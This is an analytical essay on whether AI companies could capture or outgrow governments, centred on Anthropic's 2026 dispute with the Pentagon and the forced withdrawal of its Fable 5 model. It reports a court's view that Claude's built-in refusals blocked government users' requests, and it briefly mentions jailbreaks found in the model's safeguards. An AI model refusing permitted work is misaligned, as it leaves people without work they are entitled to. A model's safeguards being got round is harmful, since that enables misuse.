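# Whether AI companies could outgrow or capture the states meant to control them

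## How AI companies could gain power over governments

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments regulate these companies, buy their products and increasingly treat their models as a matter of national security. As the models improve, some observers expect governments to take control of the companies. Others expect the companies to keep or gain the advantage, because officials know less than the companies do, come under their influence, or cannot do without what they supply.

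On 17 June 2026, the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large industrial democracies, had lunch with more than a dozen heads of AI companies at Evian in the French Alps. President Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. President Macron, the host, sat between Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce. Altman also met separately with many of the leaders. Axios' *New global order* (2026) took the lunch as a sign that AI companies are "now the equivalent of nation-states". Only one earlier G7 summit, at Deauville in 2011, had given business leaders a formal session, according to Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026).

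On a plainer reading, the executives were guests at the lunch. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Newsday, 2026) reports that five days earlier, Anthropic had taken its two newest models offline to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. The company said the government's security concern did not warrant the step. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) adds that Anthropic shut the models down worldwide and without advance notice.

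France, rather than the companies, set the agenda. It chose subjects that Trump was willing to discuss, and broad regulation of digital technology was not among them. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) concluded that the summit did not address the need for stronger public guardrails on AI, although the AI executives appeared to favour closer cooperation. On that account, a government kept regulation off the agenda. The executives' support committed them to little, though. Chesterman observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose any specific proposal in practice.

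Gautam Mukunda, who writes about management, remarked in The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* that leaders who saw the executives as too important to leave out had invited them. His remark fits both readings, and a seating plan is not enough to choose between them. A better test is what happens when a government wants something that a company does not want to give.

### Who gains from gradual progress

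If AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, lasts many years, governments have time to keep control of AI companies. Officials can watch the models improve, pass laws, and coerce a company that resists. They have more reason to act the more a model matters for war or cybersecurity. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how this could happen in the United States. Officials first demand test results, incident reports, and disclosure of large computing clusters. Then they claim a say over risky releases. Later steps include classified projects inside the companies and government priority for chips and power. Seizing a company becomes a serious option only if these measures fail, or after a crisis. Power could therefore shift to the government while the companies are still privately owned, and anyone watching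 only for nationalisation would miss it.

Governments can also undo the rules they have set for AI companies. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

Over time, AI companies can also lobby legislators, hire officials, and build their models into the daily work of ministries and armies. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal argues that the leading developers start with an advantage because they understand their technology better than regulators do. Segal also reports that the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. The private figure is more than thirty times larger, though the two do not measure quite the same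 thing. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, argues that rules written for today's models would be out of date by the time they took effect.

Whether AI companies gain power over governments depends partly on the speed of AI progress, but also largely on whether a government's knowledge and alternatives grow faster than its dependence. A defence ministry might spend three years learning to test AI models while moving its planning onto one company's model. It would end up better informed but in a weaker position. In a fast takeoff, in which one company pulls far ahead of all others within months, governments would have little time to learn or develop alternatives, and companies would have little time to make governments dependent on them.

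### Captured states and outgrown states

People who worry about corporate power often treat two claims as one. The first is that companies will capture the state, meaning that officials could still compel a company but choose not to. The second is that companies will outgrow the state, meaning that officials try to compel a company but cannot, whatever the law says. The two claims call for different evidence and different remedies. An election, a scandal or stricter rules on the jobs officials can take after leaving government can undo capture, but none of these helps a government that has lost the means to enforce its orders.

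The British East India Company did something like outgrow states in India and capture the one in Britain. It won the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765, and it ran courts and minted coins in the territory it ruled. Its army of roughly 260,000 soldiers was about twice the size of Britain's, and much of India had no means of compelling it. In London, Mukunda notes, nearly a quarter of the House of Commons in the 1770s held the company's stock or drew its pay. But the British state could still act against the company, and after the Indian rebellion of 1857 it nationalised the company and took its lands and army. Mukunda tells the story as a warning, and the century Britain took to act supports that reading. The case also shows that a company can hold sovereign power in one country while remaining subject to the law of another.

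### What would prove capture

Some scholars of regulation now use a standard for proving capture that even those shareholdings in the Commons would not meet. The modern theory dates from 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. In his account, politicians supply the regulation that industries demand. An industry would have to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer, so it usually prefers rules that keep newcomers out. Stigler's example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost the public $5 billion or more a year, though about half that amount in cash would have pleased the industry equally well. Each consumer loses too little to organise against such a rule, while the industry gains enough to make lobbying worthwhile. For AI, the equivalent might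 be a licence that only established developers can afford.

Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, and his evidence was thin. He found that in the early 1930s American states with short railway hauls set tighter weight limits for trucks, which competed with railways mainly over short distances. This pattern suggests the railways' influence, but public-spirited officials could also have produced it, because states with long hauls tend to be thinly populated and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there.

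Later economists looked more closely at how companies influence officials. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed models of informational lobbying, coercive pressure on officials, and the revolving door (the movement of people between government posts and the companies those posts oversee). According to *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó also used "regulation" in a broad sense that includes every form of state intervention in the economy. This broad sense is useful for AI because many of the decisions at stake concern contracts, exports or subsidies and involve no regulator in the ordinary sense.

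Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard because they thought critics saw capture behind almost any regulatory failure. By their definition, capture occurs when an industry's deliberate actions repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. To prove it, a critic must say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could refute. The critic must then show that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry acted on purpose and plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that an industry benefits from a rule is not enough, because officials may have made a mistake or the rule may also serve the public.

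Some famous evidence of capture fails this test. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. He wrote that the commission would in time come round to the railways' view and protect them from harsher laws. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that Olney was an interested party making a prediction, and that separate evidence is needed to show what the commission did. They also distinguish weak capture, in which the public still gains from regulation but less than it should, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely new policy and agency.

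The standard is hard to apply. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that the public interest could be inferred from the statutes a legislature has passed, but this doesn't help where no statute exists and is misleading where the industry helped write it. Intent is even harder to prove. Carpenter and Moss require that the industry knowingly push policy away from the public interest, and they accept that this may exclude some real capture. On a strict reading, it would exclude lobbying by an AI executive who sincerely believes that light rules serve the public.

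### Power without lobbying

A company may also get its way without asking, when officials hold back because they fear the harm that would follow if it failed, left or invested less. Political scientists call this structural power. Charles Lindblom gave the best-known account of it in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He argued that governments need jobs and growth, and businesses decide whether to provide them, so officials attend to what businesses want even without being lobbied.

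Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke added in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (2014) that companies can use this power deliberately, and that its strength depends on whether the company or the state needs the other more. In the 2008 crisis, large American banks could not defy their regulators because their future income depended on the US market. HSBC earned most of its revenue outside Britain, so it could stay out of the British government's plan to recapitalise the whole industry. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) describes a similar exposure in Singapore, where the technology industry contributed 17.7% of GDP in 2024, and suggests that a threat to relocate could be enough to deter strict oversight there.

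Governments face a more immediate problem when they depend on an AI company they cannot quickly replace. The company has leverage because it can withhold its services, and going without them until a replacement is ready would harm the government more than giving in. The government has not been captured or outgrown, since it could still compel the company, but doing so would cause harm it wants to avoid. That harm would lessen as soon as a second supplier was ready.

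### Whether companies hold a form of sovereignty

In a 2021 essay that Segal quotes, Bremmer wrote that the big technology companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space, which he described as beyond regulators' reach. Governments now rely on the companies' cloud systems, data centres and satellites, and only a few companies have the data, computing power and talent to build advanced AI. Bremmer acknowledges the European Union's digital laws and the American antitrust suits, but argues that none of them changed who writes the rules of the digital world.

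The usual reply is that states still control force, territory, courts and taxes. Stigler, a critic of regulators, thought the power to coerce was the one basic resource that a state does not share with any citizen, however powerful. Digital space also depends on physical machines, which are located in some state's territory. Singh and Reuel list chips, electricity and public cloud services among the things a government could cut off. Anthropic's compliance in June 2026 fits this reply well. Chesterman grants that states have formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves, yet a small number of companies still decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Officials with the power to ban a model also need enough information to decide which models to ban.

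AI companies' power over governments also depends on the state. The US government issued the order that took Anthropic's models offline, and the other G7 members could only ask for access back. Segal warns that the companies could themselves cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or content. Other countries may find it hard to distinguish American state power from American corporate power.

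Governments and AI companies may be making each other more powerful. Singh and Reuel object to treating the relationship purely as a contest, since each side can build the other up as well as hold it back. A government might fund chip-making and shield its national champions from antitrust action, while the companies supply it with surveillance tools, weapons and economic growth. By 2025 Bremmer had moved towards this view. He wrote that states had struck back, with American export bans on advanced chips and a Chinese crackdown on the technology sector, and that some technologists who once hoped to escape the state were now trying to capture it. He came to fear a fusion of governments and technology companies, in which public institutions serve the aims of a narrow technology elite. If he is right, the public can lose even when a government gets everything it wants from a company.

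### Four questions for each case

Claims this general are hard to test, but individual disputes between governments and companies are easier to assess. For each dispute, we can ask what the government wanted, what the company could withhold or threaten, who gave way, and whether the result lasted.

In an invented example, a country's tax office relies on one company's AI model to pay refunds. The government drafts a law to obtain the company's records of failed safety tests. The company says it will leave the country if the law passes, which would stop refunds for about eight months while the tax office changed supplier, so ministers drop the law. Fourteen months later the tax office has a second supplier, parliament passes the law, and the company hands over the records. The government gave way only while the company was indispensable. If ministers had dropped the law because the company's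 lobbyists had won them over, with no threat to refunds, capture would be the more likely explanation, though Carpenter and Moss would ask for more proof. If parliament had passed the law and the company had ignored it, and no court or police force could make it obey, the company would have outgrown the state.

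## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude

In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits on how the military could use Claude, its AI model. Anthropic refused. Within a week the government told every federal agency to stop using Claude and formally declared Anthropic a risk to national security. Two courts have since reviewed the punishment and reached opposite results. The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Neither side disputes most of the facts in it.

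### A contract with two limits

The military began using Claude in connection with operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Pentagon security officials gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

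Anthropic set looser terms for the military than for its ordinary customers. Military users could, for example, use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence or for offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI model identifies a target, determines that the conditions for an attack are met, and launches the strike by itself. Anthropic could not see what military users typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

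In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. Officials told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous killing. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise of lawful use could not resolve his concern.

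The Pentagon had its own reasons for refusing Anthropic's limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a rule that applied to all suppliers. Officials also objected to giving a supplier any say over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the military could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Judge Lin treated this as an offer to be flexible, but an officer in the middle of an operation might well see it as a veto.

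An Anthropic executive had asked one of the Pentagon's software vendors about the use of Claude in a military operation, and Michael took the question as a challenge. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's competence. Before any punishment, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, has made the Pentagon's case in general terms. It argues that a company is free to criticise the government and turn down its business, but cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". In its view, decisions about war belong to officials who answer to voters. Anthropic accepted part of this argument. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.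 He had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

### Two threats that did not fit together

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive who was there, and whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Then he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

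Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would issue a supply-chain risk designation, a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and cut the company off from the Pentagon, its partners and the rest of the government. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies give priority to orders for national defence. The Pentagon would then declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits.

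The threats of compulsion and a ban contradict each other as statements about Claude, because the first treats it as a product the military must have and the second as one the military must be protected from. Lin later counted this contradiction as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. The threats make more sense together as bargaining, since both make refusal worse for Anthropic. But they implied different guesses about how much the Pentagon needed the company, since compulsion makes sense if Claude cannot be replaced and a ban makes sense if it can.

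Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and went further than the president, writing that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, his statement barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

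Afterwards, on Monday 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk that Anthropic posed, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the formal determination. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, saying "I think we are very close here". By then civilian agencies had begun dropping Claude too, including the regulator that oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee American home loans.

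### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a globalised industry had left military computer systems open to attack. This law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national-security systems if there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Congress added the second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, in 2018. Other agencies can also use it, and it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage information technology or "otherwise manipulate" it. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

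On 26 March, Lin, a trial judge in San Francisco, suspended the president's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under the 2010 law. On 27 August she issued a final ruling against all three. She read the 2010 law as aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and not at a supplier's open refusal of a contract term. She also found that officials had skipped required steps. Pentagon rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth's notices to Congress omitted the required discussion of milder measures.

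The technical case for the designation weakened as the lawsuit went on. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic replied with sworn evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the model is on Pentagon systems, and that the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. The government did not rebut this evidence. Its lawyers then dropped the point and argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. They conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left a lack of trust in Anthropic as the remaining basis for the designation.

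Lin concluded that officials had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government. Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth had accused the company in his announcement of "a master class in arrogance". Lin found that officials had also breached the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no notice and no chance to respond before they acted.

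Lin's finding of retaliation is hard to dismiss because it rests largely on what officials themselves wrote. But the timing helps the government a little. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he tied it to the contract term. Lin answered that newspapers had been covering the dispute since January, and that the government had undercut its own argument. Its lawyers said they would have feared tampering whatever the contract allowed, so signing it would not have removed the supposed danger.

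Anthropic challenged the designation under the 2018 law directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He noted first that Anthropic trains Claude with built-in restrictions, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The argument over the overseas operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

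The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. In urgent national security cases, the 2018 law lets an agency act first and hear from the supplier afterwards, and the majority thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

Katsas's account of the technology is open to challenge. Lin described one occasion when Claude refused government requests. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Any rival the Pentagon might buy instead could also be called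 opaque and unpredictable. If opacity and built-in refusals are enough grounds for exclusion, an agency could exclude nearly any frontier AI developer whenever it chose.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she disagreed with the majority about what the 2018 law means by a supply-chain risk. The summary says she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition, but that was the majority's position, so the summary almost certainly omits a "not". If so, she and Lin reached similar conclusions about different laws. Frazier (2026) also disagrees with the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that it relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different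 kind of threat.

The judges split partly because the two laws are worded differently, and an American company fits "any person" more easily than "an adversary". But both definitions begin with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, so the judges also had to decide whether a supplier needs bad intentions to count as a risk. Lin thought it did. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes a petition in which Anthropic complains that the majority's rule gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive.

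The judges also differed in how much they trusted the Pentagon. In April all three appeals judges, including Henderson, had declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but saw no reason to defer to a fear that the government's own lawyers had largely abandoned.

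The two rulings can both stand because they concern different orders. The Pentagon may bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and defence contractors may use it in their other work. Government lawyers conceded before Lin that no statute authorised Hegseth's wider boycott.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases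 are a small sample, but the designation is less settled than it looked after the September ruling.

### What each side could do without

Officials thought replacing Claude would take about half a year. Trump and Hegseth both allowed six months, and in early March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a deadline that would have fallen at the start of September. The government wanted Anthropic, which it had just called a danger, to keep supplying it during that period. Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the handover.

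According to Judge Lin's ruling, the Pentagon was still using Claude in late August. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in March, but government lawyers argued to Lin months later that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. Her temporary order may explain some of the delay, but it did not require the Pentagon to keep Claude, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force throughout.

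Even so, this dependence gave Anthropic less leverage than it might seem. The company could not have switched off the copies of Claude that the military already had, only withheld support and new models. Instead, it offered to help the military move to another supplier. A government that holds a working copy of a model can manage without the supplier for a while, but it will have difficulty once a better model appears.

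On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced that it would make Mythos, a new model, available for defensive cybersecurity work. It had already briefed senior officials across several agencies. On 17 April Amodei met White House officials for what Anthropic described as "productive and constructive" discussions about working together. Lin cites news reports from around then that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so one of the department's agencies was apparently adopting Mythos while Hegseth's lawyers were telling judges that Anthropic could not be trusted with military systems.

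Lin took this as further proof that the fear of sabotage was a pretext. It also suggests that Anthropic had gained leverage. In February officials had thought they could replace Claude with some inconvenience, but by April they wanted a model that Anthropic controlled and were prepared to talk. However, the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reports that in early September Michael insisted Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk for the department and the defence industry.

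Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. OpenAI and the Pentagon said they had agreed on some kind of "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memorandum to his staff, though he had an interest in criticizing a rival that had just taken his customer. If he was right, the Pentagon had found a supplier that would do without real limits; if not, it had granted OpenAI something close to what it was punishing Anthropic for wanting. Either way, the quick replacement made Anthropic's refusal much less damaging to the Pentagon.

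Anthropic had more at stake than the contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year on average. It told Lin that if all the orders took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers tied to the Pentagon, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it to ask what the orders meant for them. One partner had already switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role.

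Most of that loss seems not to have happened, though Anthropic has since said the designation cost it billions. Lin suspended the broadest orders after four weeks. The government pointed to news of Anthropic's rising revenue in April and June as a sign that the company had suffered no real stigma. Lin reasonably gave this little weight, because her order was protecting the company by then. But the appeals court gave Anthropic no such protection from the designation under the 2018 law, and the company still grew. It went public on 19 November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest share offering ever, while still excluded from Pentagon work.

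### Who gave way

The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic wanted to keep its two limits on that use. Neither side gave way, and Anthropic lost the right to supply the Pentagon.

People who expect AI companies to become more powerful than states can point to Anthropic, which refused the world's strongest military and then carried out a record share offering. Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had so many other customers. But its survival also owed a good deal to a federal judge. Hegseth's boycott was the order most likely to cripple the company, and Anthropic could not stop it without going to court. When it lost in court in Washington, it asked for a rehearing. Anthropic had not outgrown the state if it needed one branch of government to protect it from another. There is also little sign that it had captured the state, since it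 had persuaded neither Hegseth nor the president.

The dispute is also hard to read as a simple victory for the state, because the government had no legal right to use its strongest form of pressure. Anthropic could bear losing the Pentagon's business. The greater danger was that its private customers would be scared away, and the government lost in court on that point.

Some of the fear the orders caused has outlasted them. After the September ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely, which is more than the ruling requires. Technology trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment, with no findings or process beforehand. The next company with doubts about an "any lawful use" clause will know what happened to Anthropic. This deterrent effect may be the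 Pentagon's largest gain from the dispute, but it is also the hardest to measure, because a company that signs quietly leaves no court record.

The government never carried out its other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether the law could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. It is easier to restrict a company's models than to force the company to supply them. When officials used export controls against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company took both offline. An order under the Defense Production Act might also have cancelled the two contractual limits immediately, since they were only terms in a contract. But Anthropic trains the refusals that worried Katsas into the model. Removing them would mean training a new version, and the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic's own engineers to do that work well against their employer's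 will.

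## The forced withdrawal of two Claude models and federal review of new releases

A little over three months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the Commerce Department took the company's two newest models off the market in a single evening. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that made government review of new AI models voluntary. By the end of June, OpenAI was also holding back a model at officials' request. In August the administration finished rules for reviewing future models but has refused to publish them. The government had been a dissatisfied customer in the dispute over Claude's military use, but it was now deciding whether anyone could use a model.

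### What the executive order says

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the main US agency for electronic spying, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

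Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model it was building would be covered, and could let the government examine the model for up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The developer and the government would then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly to better defend critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when those partners get the model, so the public could wait longer than 30 days for access.

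The order says that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what officials may do under that part, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order also gives companies no rights that they could enforce in court. The Commerce Department already had power over exports and used it on 12 June.

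### The alarm over Fable 5

Anthropic had just released Fable 5, the public version of a more restricted model called Mythos 5. Fable had safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the administration on the Thursday of that week to report that his company had found jailbreaks, or ways around the safeguards. Amazon stood to lose from a ban because it is a large investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so its warning is hard to dismiss as an attack on a competitor.

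David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, made the government's case in public. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein for the national security law website Lawfare, Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. If so, the government did not mean to keep the models off the market permanently.

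Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The letter from Commerce arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. As Anthropic understood it, someone had asked Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The company added that no developer can rule out narrow jailbreaks, so the government's standard would stop nearly all new releases.

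The two sides may have been answering different questions. A jailbreak that finds minor flaws in one test might find worse ones in the hands of a determined attacker, and national security officials have reason to worry about that. Still, one such test is weak evidence for recalling a product that, by Anthropic's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, yet it was a company that raised the alarm, which fits with the government's shortage of AI experts.

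### How a rule about foreigners removed the models for everyone

Export controls let a government forbid the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreigners. The Commerce Department usually has to propose a new rule and invite comments, but it can avoid this delay by sending one company a private "is informed" letter, which says that a certain transaction now needs a licence. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein writes that it had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

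The letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign national could access either model, in the United States or abroad. The rule covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone to avoid breaking the rule. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the government's records, alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply.

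Transformer argues that officials knew Anthropic had no other way to comply, and that they wanted the models off the market for Americans too. The official's remark about keeping the model locked down supports this. A government worried only about foreign users would have had more reason to give Anthropic time to check who its users were.

The law was a poor fit for that purpose. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. One rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses in listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter covered foreigners of every nationality, and it did not explain what military-intelligence use the models had made possible.

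A harder problem for the department is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. American rules treat the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers needed to run a copy, stay on Anthropic's servers. The department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access because, Rozenshtein notes, the controls had not traditionally covered it.

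The department could reply that access to a model's answers gives away some of the technology. A rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation, and Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing the answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The same rules exclude object code, although a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make sharing a chatbot's answers one.

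Rozenshtein offered the government a better argument, that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it helped someone build a cyberweapon. But to justify a ban on the whole model, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. He called the legal authority plausible, but he was writing before the letter became public. The Harvard essay, which drew on the letter's text, was more sceptical.

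### Why Anthropic complied

Anthropic had taken the Pentagon to court over the supply-chain risk designation, but it did not sue over the June letter. In its statement, it said it was following a "legal directive" and called the episode a "misunderstanding" that it hoped to clear up soon. Rozenshtein reported that both sides had signalled they wanted a quick settlement, and that the government wanted one because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

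A lawsuit would probably not have ended the export controls sooner. Commerce lifted them after eighteen days, while in the Pentagon case Anthropic waited about four weeks for its first court order against the punishment. The company also could not have legally kept the models running while it argued, because deliberately breaking export rules is a crime. The Export Control Reform Act, the main law behind the controls, also exempts decisions made under it from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic could still have made constitutional claims or argued that the department had exceeded its powers, but those cases are harder to win.

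Suing would also have been awkward because Anthropic would have been fighting a result much like one it had publicly asked for. Two days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He had also written that the government should be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic repeated this view while complying, and added that such a power needed a basis in law and a fair process. It could have argued in court that export law did not give the government this power.

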